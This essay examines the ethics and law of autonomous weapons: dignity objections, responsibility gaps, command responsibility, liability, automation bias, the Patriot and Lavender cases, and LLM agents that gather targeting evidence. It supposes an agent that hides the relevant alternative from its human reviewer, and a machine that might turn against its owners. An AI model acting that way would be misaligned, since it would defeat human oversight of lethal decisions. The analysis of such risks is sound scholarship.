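Even if a weapon passed every test and never attacked an unlawful target, some critics would still object that a machine violates people's dignity when it decides to kill them. They argue that a machine does not understand what a life is worth, so it should not decide who lives or dies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres took a similar view in 2019, when he called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus, who quotes him, thinks repugnance is a poor guide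 to ethics, because people are sometimes disgusted by harmless things and untroubled by wicked ones.

Leveringhaus replies that deliberately killing civilians violates their dignity whatever the weapon, so the objection has to concern combatants, whom the law allows soldiers to kill. If a programmer sends out a weapon to attack enemy soldiers, the programmer has decided that enemy soldiers will die, and the machine only determines which ones. Leveringhaus compares this with a mortar shell, which can't recognise its victim's worth either and may kill one man and miss another because of where they happened to be standing. If the shell doesn't violate the dead man's dignity, it is hard to see why the machine would.

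Critics can answer that the man who fires the mortar understands what death is and may be risking his own life. Leveringhaus responds with the example of NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, in which pilots released their bombs from 15,000 feet and never saw the people below. He doubts that those pilots were thinking mainly about the value of human life. But modern weapons don't always create this distance. Howard points out that the crew of a remotely piloted drone may watch a man for hours, see his wife and children, and know him far better than an artillery officer would.

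The comparison with shells and bombs shows that critics cannot condemn autonomous weapons as an affront to dignity and still approve of all other weapons. They could accept that much ordinary killing in war is also an affront to dignity, though Leveringhaus thinks this would lead towards pacifism. They could also look for a difference, such as that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, sorts people by their appearance before it kills them. But soldiers also do this when they shoot at a uniform.

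It is even harder to treat dignity as a reason that outweighs any number of lives. Suppose an army must clear fighters out of a village, and soldiers would accidentally kill ten villagers while machines would kill two. Most villagers would presumably choose the machines. Someone who forbids the machines for the sake of human dignity has to explain to the villagers why eight more of them should die.

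Leveringhaus prefers his own, more modest argument that a soldier can decide not to kill. An enemy soldier smoking a cigarette outside his bunker is a lawful target, but someone who has him in her sights may feel pity or mercy and let him finish it. Once an autonomous weapon has found him, it will carry out its program, and nobody will have a chance to reconsider. Even a pilot at 15,000 feet has to decide whether to release the bomb. Leveringhaus accepts that losing this choice could be justified if autonomous weapons saved enough lives, but he puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use them.

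## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

No test can rule out every mistake, so an army that uses autonomous weapons must expect one of them to kill someone unlawfully sooner or later. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. The software identified the soldiers correctly, and its orders were clear. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly stand trial for what the aircraft did, and that using such weapons would therefore be wrong.

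### The argument in steps

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer, morally and legally, for the deaths in it.
2. Unless they were negligent, the programmers cannot fairly answer for the bombing. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
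3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it, because the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less her orders determine what it does.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because holding someone responsible makes sense only if punishment is possible, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. Nobody else could answer for it.
6. So armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow never states step 5, but his argument depends on it. He accepts that an army could simply declare the commander responsible. That would risk punishing her for something she did not control, so he concludes that the weapons are unfair either to their victims or to the officers who use them.

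He has a stronger kind of autonomy in mind than the Pentagon does. His aircraft acts on something like beliefs and values of its own, and revises them as it learns. He thinks existing weapons raise no new moral question, because they resemble other long-range weapons that can go astray. His argument therefore does not apply to the Harpy, or to the small aircraft the captain sent to look for howitzers.

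### Whether a just war needs someone to blame

Sparrow defends step 1 mainly as a matter of respect. He writes that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also gives a practical reason: courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they can't identify the people responsible. He allows for accidents, since a weapon fails his test only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties. He thinks anti-personnel mines already fail it.

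Leveringhaus points out that philosophers disagree about step 1. Some judge a killing by the killer's intentions, others by whether the victim had become liable to attack, for example by posing an unjust threat. On the second view, a machine might permissibly kill an attacker even if nobody can answer for the machine. This weakens step 1 for lawful targets, but not for Sparrow's own case, because the soldiers in the column had stopped being a threat and killing them was wrong on either view.

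Another reply is that a rare death for which nobody is responsible doesn't justify a ban if everyone has taken due care. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, cite the philosopher Vincent Müller, who observes that in civilian life we expect only due care from people. Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, suggests that a society could accept the risk collectively, as it does with road traffic. Governments set speed limits knowing that some people will die, and hardly anyone blames them for each death.

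The comparison with traffic is weak, because the people at risk on the roads also use them and can vote against the government, while villagers on the enemy's side can do neither. Müller's reply is better, since the duty of care applies no matter who bears the risk. It leaves Sparrow with a more modest premise, that a weapon is unacceptable if it often kills unlawfully and nobody can answer for it. Sparrow then has to show in steps 2 to 5 that this would happen often.

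### What the programmers answer for

Sparrow compares holding programmers responsible for a learning machine to holding parents responsible for children who have left home. Royakkers and Olsthoorn, following the political scientist Marcus Schulzke, object that a learning weapon can find new solutions only within limits set by its initial programming, whereas parents can't set such limits on an adult. The designers of Sparrow's aircraft could have prevented it from bombing anyone who had signalled surrender, provided it could recognise the signal.

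In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) proposes three tests of responsibility: whether a person had a duty of care, what they knew or should have known, and what part they played in causing the harm. Programmers have a professional duty to build in basic protections, such as the principle of distinction, even if ordered to leave them out. Bellaby thinks programmers who do everything one could reasonably expect still bear a little responsibility, because the weapon could not have acted without their work. This claim is doubtful, since a careful programmer may help to cause the deaths without being at fault.

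A warning to the buyer doesn't always clear the designers of responsibility either. Royakkers and Olsthoorn suggest that designers may have a duty not to supply a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, even if they disclose the problem. In practice, armed forces rarely hold designers responsible for accidents that result from poor design. Royakkers and Olsthoorn mention a robotic gun in South Africa that malfunctioned in October 2007 and fired 500 high-explosive rounds, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring fourteen. If nobody is held responsible for such an accident because nobody investigates the design, the remedy is a better investigation. Sparrow is concerned with a different gap, in which even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame.

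### The commander who takes a known risk

Sparrow agrees that if autonomy meant only unpredictability, commanders would be responsible for autonomous weapons, as gunners are for stray shells. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses is different, and compares it to a child soldier. Although a child assassin may be more likely than a bomb to kill the right person, the commander doesn't control the child, who is too young to be fully responsible.

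Leveringhaus replies that this excuses the commander too easily. She cannot know that the aircraft will bomb a particular column at a particular moment, but she knows that such weapons behave in unforeseen ways and may attack the wrong people. If she launches it anyway, she imposes that risk on everyone in the area and must answer for whether the risk was reasonable.

The example of child soldiers supports Leveringhaus more than Sparrow. Most people blame the warlord who arms the children, and the law also holds him responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. The judges could convict him without finding him guilty of whatever the children then did. States could similarly make it a crime to launch a weapon without adequate control over it.

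Blaming people for the risks they take raises a problem philosophers call moral luck. Suppose two captains launch the same badly tested aircraft over similar towns, and only one aircraft kills anybody. Both captains took the same risk, yet most people would put far more blame on the one whose aircraft killed someone. *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018), a US Army Research Laboratory note, gives the example of a driver who regularly rolls through a stop sign, as nearly all the neighbours do, and one day hits a child. The driver deserves blame even though the neighbours were just as careless, and so does the captain whose aircraft killed someone. Moral luck is a puzzle about blame in general, so it gives no special defence to people who use autonomous weapons.

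In the one remaining kind of case, a commander launches a thoroughly tested weapon in a suitable place, with good reason to expect lawful conduct, and it still bombs the column. She is then no more to blame than a careful driver whose brakes fail without warning. Royakkers and Olsthoorn cite the lawyer Charles Dunlap's view that commanders need a reasonable understanding of the foreseeable consequences and are not responsible for unforeseeable ones. But if a weapon is unpredictable in general, that is a reason not to launch it, and an officer who knows this can't use it as an excuse afterwards. The responsibility gap therefore covers rare failures of well-tested weapons, and Sparrow's revised premise does not rule out a weapon because of those.

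### What a criminal court would require

A reckless officer may escape conviction for a war crime because Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires prosecutors to prove intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. If a captain believes there is a one-in-500 chance that her aircraft will attack people who have surrendered, she neither intends such an attack nor knows that it will happen.

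Other courts have accepted a less culpable state of mind. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read that word as including recklessness but not negligence. A captain who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk with civilians' lives might be guilty on this reading but not under the Rome Statute. National law may also allow lesser charges, such as dereliction of duty or killing by gross negligence.

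Many writers turn to command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. Royakkers and Olsthoorn think the doctrine will usually cover armed robots.

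The doctrine of command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons well. It requires a crime by somebody else, and a machine that cannot form criminal intent commits no crime for the commander to prevent. Royakkers and Olsthoorn illustrate their view with a commander who uses a robot in circumstances that make its use illegal. That commander could be directly guilty without the doctrine, but prosecutors would have to prove intent. This leaves a gap in criminal law even where someone is plainly to blame, because a careless commander can escape conviction for a machine's killing when she would be guilty if her soldiers had done the same.

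Bellaby holds that politicians and senior officers would need to face punishment for a weapon's unjustified killings as if they had done the killing themselves. This might make them reluctant to deploy the weapons, which is part of his point. But it would also punish careful leaders along with reckless ones, which would fully justify Sparrow's worry about injustice to officers.

### Sharing responsibility

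Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine separately, and leaves out the people who buy weapons and decide when armies may use them. Bellaby thinks senior policymakers bear some of the heaviest responsibility, because they decide whether the weapon will be available and set the limits on its use. Bellaby's argument is a good reason to reject step 5.

Bellaby also denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. Erskine (2024) takes the same view in *AI and the future of IR*, a study of moral agency in international relations. If a minister, a general and a captain together approve a launch they know to be reckless, each is fully to blame. But Bellaby calls the soldier who presses the launch button causally insignificant, because someone else would have pressed it. By the same reasoning, any member of a firing squad could escape blame, yet the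 law expects soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders.

Blame can be shared only if somebody in the chain was at fault. Royakkers and Olsthoorn mention the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of working out each person's share of responsibility when many people contribute to a harm. For example, the captain wrongly believed that her aircraft could detect civilians, and an investigator might find that the engineers should have told her it couldn't. But if everyone acted reasonably on what they knew, their combined contributions would not amount to blame. A criminal court can't combine them anyway, because prosecutors have to prove each defendant's own knowledge and intent.

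### Accepting responsibility in advance

Arkin's design for the ethical governor includes a "responsibility advisor". Before a mission, it informs the people using the robot what they will be responsible for and requires their explicit acceptance. Anyone who later overrides a blocked attack must also accept responsibility for the override. Arkin does not want to blame the machine. St Amant and colleagues quote his 2007 remark that "the robot is off the hook regarding responsibility".

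The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens apply the same idea to Sparrow's aircraft. As Royakkers and Olsthoorn explain it, a sufficiently senior officer would agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapon did, in exchange for the prestige of high rank. If no officer would agree, the army should not use the weapon.

Holding an officer responsible is less unfair if she freely signed an agreement to accept responsibility, which answers part of Sparrow's objection. But signing can't make her guilty. A court wouldn't send a mother to prison for her son's robbery, even if she offered to go, because she didn't rob anyone. The dead soldiers' relatives would know whom to ask for an explanation, but the officer might understand no better than they do why the aircraft dropped its bombs.

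Requiring an officer to sign does more good before the launch than after it, because it gives her a clear duty to find out what the weapon can do. If she signs without finding out, she is at fault in the ordinary way. Devitt's advance control directives work like this, because they set out what the commander must understand before agreeing. The blank cheque is worse in this respect, because an officer who signs it agrees to accept anything at all.

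### Paying without being at fault

States can pay for harm even when no individual is to blame. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission, went on a shooting rampage, and was later charged with murdering seventeen civilians. The United States compensated those affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. A government can likewise compensate people harmed by its autonomous weapons.

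Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that violates the laws of war to pay compensation where the case demands it. A family whose relatives die in a lawful accident can claim nothing under this rule. Liability without fault would make the state pay whenever its autonomous weapon killed someone it should not have killed, without proof of a mistake. States accepted such a rule for satellites in the Space Liability Convention of 1972, under which a state that launches one must pay for any damage it does on the ground, however careful the launch was.

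Manufacturers could also be held liable. Royakkers and Olsthoorn favour this because manufacturers know most about their products and are best placed to prevent harm. But they add that liability in Western countries generally depends on negligence, so the question of fault remains. Suing an arms company can be especially hard. Since 1988 American courts have protected military contractors from many claims about faulty designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of.

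European liability law for ordinary products has become stricter. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of negligence. A victim still has to show that the product was defective. The directive deals with commercial products, and a foreign family's claim under it against a weapon maker would be untested. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

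Liability without fault provides compensation and gives governments and companies a reason to make their weapons safer, but it doesn't blame anyone. Sparrow could fairly object that compensation from a ministry is not what respect for the dead requires, particularly if the ministry treats the payments as a normal running cost. Still, liability without fault would cover the rare cases in which nobody was at fault, where blame and punishment would be undeserved anyway.

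### Whether the machine could be responsible

Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it. He thinks none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in such a way that we would owe it something if we had punished the wrong machine. A robot like that would be a person. Its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so sending it in a soldier's place would no longer spare a life.

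People already blame much simpler machines. Hellström describes a 1995 experiment in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. In another study, people blamed a delivery robot more when it made more decisions by itself. Hellström expects blame to increase with what he calls "autonomous power", the range and complexity of what a machine can do on its own. A landmine acts alone but has little autonomous power, because all it can do is explode. He suggests that punishment might make sense for a robot that changed its behaviour in response to praise and blame. But he concedes that our inclination to blame robots doesn't show that we are right to do so.

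St Amant and colleagues argue that an agent that cares about nothing can't be held to account, because a penalty may change what it does but otherwise doesn't matter to it. They also ask which robot one would punish, since an exact copy of the guilty robot would have done the same thing. The guilty robot may also have received new software since the killing, or may depend on remote servers it shares with hundreds of others.

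Erskine doubts that an agent must be able to suffer to be held responsible. A state has no feelings of its own, yet people hold states responsible for wars of aggression. She thinks a machine would need "reflexive autonomy", the ability to examine and revise the code that guides it and to act on reasons of its own. No present machine has this, and the ship's gun that finds and shoots down missiles by itself is far from having it. Even a machine that had it might not respond to human reasons for restraint, because it would feel no pain and gain nothing from an enemy's mercy.

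Bellaby argues that such a machine would be useless as a weapon. If it could question every value its makers gave it, it could also question which side it was on, and might conclude that killing its owners would do the least harm overall. Armies trust soldiers who can refuse orders, and want them to refuse unlawful ones, so independent judgement doesn't in itself disqualify a machine. But soldiers usually share loyalties and moral habits with their commanders. A machine would have only the values programmed into it, and it would be free to discard them.

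Sparrow might accept all this, because he expects military robots to remain in a middle position, too independent for anyone else to be responsible for what they do but not independent enough to be responsible themselves. Erskine and Bellaby deny that this middle position exists. For them, a machine without full autonomy is still carrying out other people's purposes, however complicated its software, so those people remain responsible. Sparrow's example of children shows that a middle position is possible, but not that the adults who send children to fight are free of blame.

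### The "provably unavoidable" error

Englert and colleagues fear that governments will misuse their theorem about machines' moral choices. A government whose weapon has killed unlawfully could call the killing "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception" and refuse to answer for it. The researchers also expect some governments to want autonomous weapons because the weapons, like the unidentified soldiers who took over Crimea in 2014, are hard to trace to those who sent them.

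The excuse rests on a misreading of the theorem, which shows that every program will fail in some case, not that every program would have failed in this one. A different program might have spared the column. More importantly, the government didn't have to use the weapon. If it knew beforehand that some failures were certain, it chose to accept them, and it has to explain why that was reasonable. It may have a good explanation that doesn't depend on the theorem, for example that careful tests showed fewer mistakes than soldiers make.

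Englert and colleagues also propose ways to make the excuse harder to use. Every autonomous robot would have a registered legal custodian, much as a car has a registered keeper, and a unique identity showing its nation, manufacturer and model. It would also keep a log of events, digitally signed so that any later tampering could be detected. A custodian who answers for everything the robot does is in the same position as the officer with the blank cheque. The log is more useful because investigators could use it to find out what the commander knew and what the weapon detected before it fired.

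The final text of the Geneva elements includes only part of this and leaves out traceability. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, investigators had to rely on wreckage and unencrypted software. Sparrow's argument does not relieve the people who launched that drone of responsibility, because the drone had no values of its own. They sent it into a city and could not call it back. Whether they committed a crime depends on whether they had reason to think the petrol station was a military objective, and on what they knew about how often the software missed.

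## Whether the human in the process really decides

Governments often answer critics of autonomous weapons by promising that a person will approve every attack. This keeps someone responsible only if that person can change what happens. If an officer approves whatever the software recommends because she has no other information or no time to look at it, the attacks would be much the same without her.

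### Measuring what the operator adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure what they call causal responsibility, a person's influence on the outcome. They distinguish it from the operator's official duties, which may be large even when her influence is tiny. Their method uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

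Consider a weapon whose software labels each object as a target or not a target, and whose operator then decides whether to attack. Her share of the causal responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Y is the software's label, and Z is the result, either attack or no attack. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the result for someone who knows only how often attacks happen. If p(z) is the probability of result z,

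H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log<sub>2</sub> p(z)

H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the label. In this model, that uncertainty can come only from the operator. The share is 0 if the label always determines the result, and 1 if the label doesn't help predict what she will do.

Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects and labels 200 of them as targets. Two operators with the same authority each attack 200 objects. One has her own video feed, while the other sees only the software's screen:

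| | Attacks on the 200 labelled as targets | Attacks on the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with her own video | 120 | 80 |
| Operator with only the screen | 198 | 2 |

Both attack a fifth of the objects, so H(Z) is 0.72 bits for each. The operator with the video attacks 60% of the labelled targets and 10% of the rest. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 10–90 split has 0.47, so

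H(Z|Y) = 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.47 ≈ 0.57

and her share is 0.57 / 0.72, or about 79%. The same calculation for the operator with only the screen gives H(Z|Y) ≈ 0.036 and a share of about 5%.

Douer and Meyer also calculated how the operator's share depends on skill. They assumed that a fifth of the objects are targets, that the operator and the software observe different features of each object, and that the operator uses the label perfectly rationally. Her share falls below 20% if the software is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good. If both are equally good, her share is 40% to 60%. If both are equally poor, it is 60% to 80%, because a poor label is hardly worth following.

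In one more encouraging result, a rational operator relies less even on much better software if she and the designers disagree strongly about how bad different mistakes are. Her share can then rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, so an operator who minds killing civilians far more than the designers did would still have some influence.

The model also gives the same share to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, because both have the same information. But it does not account for time. If the operator has four seconds and does nothing, the attack does not happen with a human in the loop but goes ahead with a human on the loop.

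### What a high or low share means

A high share is not always good, because an operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100%. An operator who studied every case for an hour and nearly always agreed with excellent software would score about as low as one who approved every case without reading it.

The share is also an average, so it doesn't show how much a single decision mattered. The operator with only the screen refused two recommended attacks, and if those attacks would have killed two families, her refusals mattered a great deal to them. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later added measures for a single past event, which an investigator would find more useful. These also measure causal influence rather than blame. Someone who approves an attack is to blame if she had good reason to refuse it and could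 have done so, even if she almost never refuses.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying ability. The model's predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual influence and with how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it less than they should have, and so had more influence than was optimal under the model. A related demonstration, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), describes its analysis as only an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real life. Because the laboratory participants were not approving attacks, the experiments support the model better for simple classification than for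 weapons.

The exception shows why an army shouldn't simply try to maximise the human share. Overruling a good machine at random gives people more influence but causes more mistakes. A reviewer is useful when she catches the machine's errors, which she can do only if she has information the machine lacks and is willing to act on it.

### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence should raise doubts. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most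 of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The accuracy of the advice, the kind of adviser and the adviser's description all varied at random. In some rounds the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, and in others as still being tested.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. But a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right, so these figures are a better measure of reliance on AI than of bias.

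Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from what they saw, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

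Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the public did 3,510 easier rounds, about 45% of them with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice, close to the reported total of 1,592. The count therefore seems to include trials in which correct advice confirmed a correct answer, so the participant had nothing to reject.

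The result for wrong advice is more solid, and it counts against the idea that soldiers inevitably defer to machines. But it doesn't show that military training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar, and they didn't face an enemy or have to review hundreds of cases in a shift.

Both experiments also used advice that was much less reliable than an army would accept. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row may be less likely to catch the next mistake than a cadet whose adviser was wrong about half the time.

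### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew, and later an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the software that tracks aircraft and distinguishes friendly from enemy ones, and partly to established practice, which favoured the automated settings.

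According to the British defence ministry's accident summary, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile diving towards the battery, and the crew who fired on it had about a minute to respond. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only indirect contact with headquarters.

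The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had a strong reason to hurry and little information beyond what the system gave them. If the system's label had been right, waiting could have killed them. A more sceptical crew might have saved the Tornado, but a working link to people who knew which friendly aircraft were returning would probably have been a better safeguard.

People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a computer that is right. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the ship's correct identification of the Iranian airliner. This slightly overstates the system's accuracy, since its label for the airliner was misleading. But the ship's recorded data did show the airliner climbing, so a rule that operators should always distrust the computer would not have saved the passengers.

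### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system they said marked men in Gaza as suspected militants for the army to attack. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The article also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

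The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had accepted. This would move the main decision from the officer at the screen to the commanders who set that level, without making it any more careful. The military's reply has a similar weakness, because a directive establishes what analysts should do, not how long they spent doing it. Israel has not published the approval records, so outsiders cannot tell how common the 20-second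 check was.

If the officer's account is accurate, he checked only that the target was male, so he could catch the system's mistake when it picked a woman but not when it picked a male civilian.

### Cooked apples

In a chapter on civilian deaths caused by teams of people and AI, Devitt (2022) asks when operators become "cooked apples", blamed for a system they did not really control. She says people can fairly be blamed only if they understand the situation, can intervene, and are free to make their own decision. Misinformed people are not to blame unless they prevented others from informing them properly.

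The Patriot crew fail at least the first of these conditions, because the system misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile. The officer in Gaza is a harder case. If he knew about the errors and was free to ask for more evidence, he shares the blame for not asking. If his superiors expected hundreds of approvals a day and ignored objections, most of the responsibility lies with them.

Devitt expects society to punish operators after such incidents because it wants someone to be accountable, while the people who built and bought the system go unpunished. Some writers call the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt also warns that operators may become detached from what they do, or suffer lasting moral injury because they feel responsible for deaths they could not have prevented.

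Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armies wrongly treat many civilian deaths as accidents or as the work of a few bad soldiers, when the deaths follow from rules, procedures and training. Software can also contain such causes. In Devitt's example, engineers spend most of their time teaching a system to recognise military targets and very little on protected objects. An operator can't take account of a clinic that the system never shows her. But such causes shouldn't excuse everyone who works with a computer. Devitt's own conditions still allow us to blame an operator who ignores a warning she had time to read.

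### When an agent assembles the evidence

In these cases the software mostly supplied a label or a name. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents built on large language models and connected to tools such as sensors and databases. Such an agent would also decide what evidence to gather and what it means. It splits an order into smaller tasks, carries them out, checks the results and continues until it judges that it has finished.

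A commander might tell a language-model agent, "We think there's a hostage on one of these trucks, figure out which one." The agent could send another drone, discount footage from one camera as unreliable in the evening light, use information from a similar search the week before, and report the most likely truck. Older systems can handle such a request only if programmers have anticipated it. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, has a language-model agent at its centre. But she quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which includes plans to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

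Davidovic starts from the premise that human judgement matters only if it helps explain why an attack happened. Most of that explanation lies in the commander's aims and the evidence about the target. The AI agent turns the aims into tasks and decides which evidence to collect, which to discard and when to consult a person. The officer at the end of the process only approves or rejects the agent's interpretation. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police did not pass on the video that proves his alibi. The decision to leave out the video explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the charge.

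Davidovic argues that although people design and test these agents, an agent's changing memory and plans put too much distance between the designers' intentions and a particular strike. She also thinks that a person monitoring the agent while it works would need another AI system to interpret it, because it processes too much for anyone to follow.

Her argument has force, though generals have always relied on staff officers to choose what to show them. But someone can ask a staff officer why he left out a report, and blame him if he had no good reason. If an agent selects the evidence, somebody would have to accept responsibility for its choices, and that person might not understand them either.

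### Showing sources and alternatives

A better screen would weaken Davidovic's conclusion. Suppose a drone sees four trucks, a patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercepted fuel request covers more trucks than that. The agent concludes that this is an enemy supply column with some vehicles out of sight, and recommends an attack. On a basic screen, the officer sees the conclusion, a confidence of 91% and a button.

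On a better screen, the operator can open the video and read the message. The screen also shows another interpretation, that the message is about a different convoy and these trucks are carrying flour, and lists what the agent has not checked. She notices that the message doesn't mention this road and refuses the strike, so the drivers are alive because of her judgement. Davidovic therefore goes too far in claiming that such agents make a person's presence in this part of the process ineffectual "in almost any sense".

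But this works only if the screen includes the evidence that matters. If the agent writes the list of alternatives, it can leave out the right one, just as the police left out the alibi. Ordinary code could instead record every source the agent opened or discarded, in a log the language model can't edit. This fits Davidovic's recommendation that language models should not interpret every part of the system that directs the agent. An army could also give the raw evidence to a second analyst who hasn't seen the agent's conclusion, and hold fire if the two disagree. In the ResQu model's terms, that analyst has independent information, which the officer with the ready-made summary lacks.

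Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A long list of sources may therefore reassure an officer who never opens them. Armies could test whether the better screen would improve decisions about targets by planting errors in an exercise and counting how many of them officers catch with each screen.

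### What would make the review real

A minimum reviewing time is worth having only if the reviewer has something to check. More time would not have helped the Patriot crew much unless they could have used it to contact someone. Horowitz and Kahn note that existing research links time pressure to automation bias. In their own experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds they both had less time and saw less of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

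The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but no one assigned the training at random. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could do harm, since people with a little knowledge relied on AI most. Practice with a system that sometimes fails, including chances to catch its errors, seems more promising than a lecture on how neural networks work.

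Tracking operators' workload could reveal when they have stopped reviewing properly. Devitt proposes adapting workplace health and safety methods to identify mental and psychological risks, and asking operators structured questions about how responsible they feel for decisions. These methods are meant to detect the problem, and an army would still have to relieve tired operators or slow the work down. A more direct check would be to insert known false targets into the queue, with the weapons disconnected, and count how many the operator approves. Airport security does something similar when it adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. The count would show whether operators were paying attention, which their approval rate alone can't, because that rate would also be high if the software were usually right.

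Limiting the number of targets each officer reviews would allow more time for each one. In an eight-hour shift, an officer can approve 1,440 targets at 20 seconds each, but only 16 at half an hour each. A limit of 16 per shift would therefore make a half-hour review possible, though it couldn't ensure that the officer used the time well. The army could handle more targets by employing more reviewers.

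That would give up much of what armies want from the software. According to Kahn and colleagues, the American Maven Smart System let about 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 handle as many targets, each target gets about a hundredth of the staff time. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

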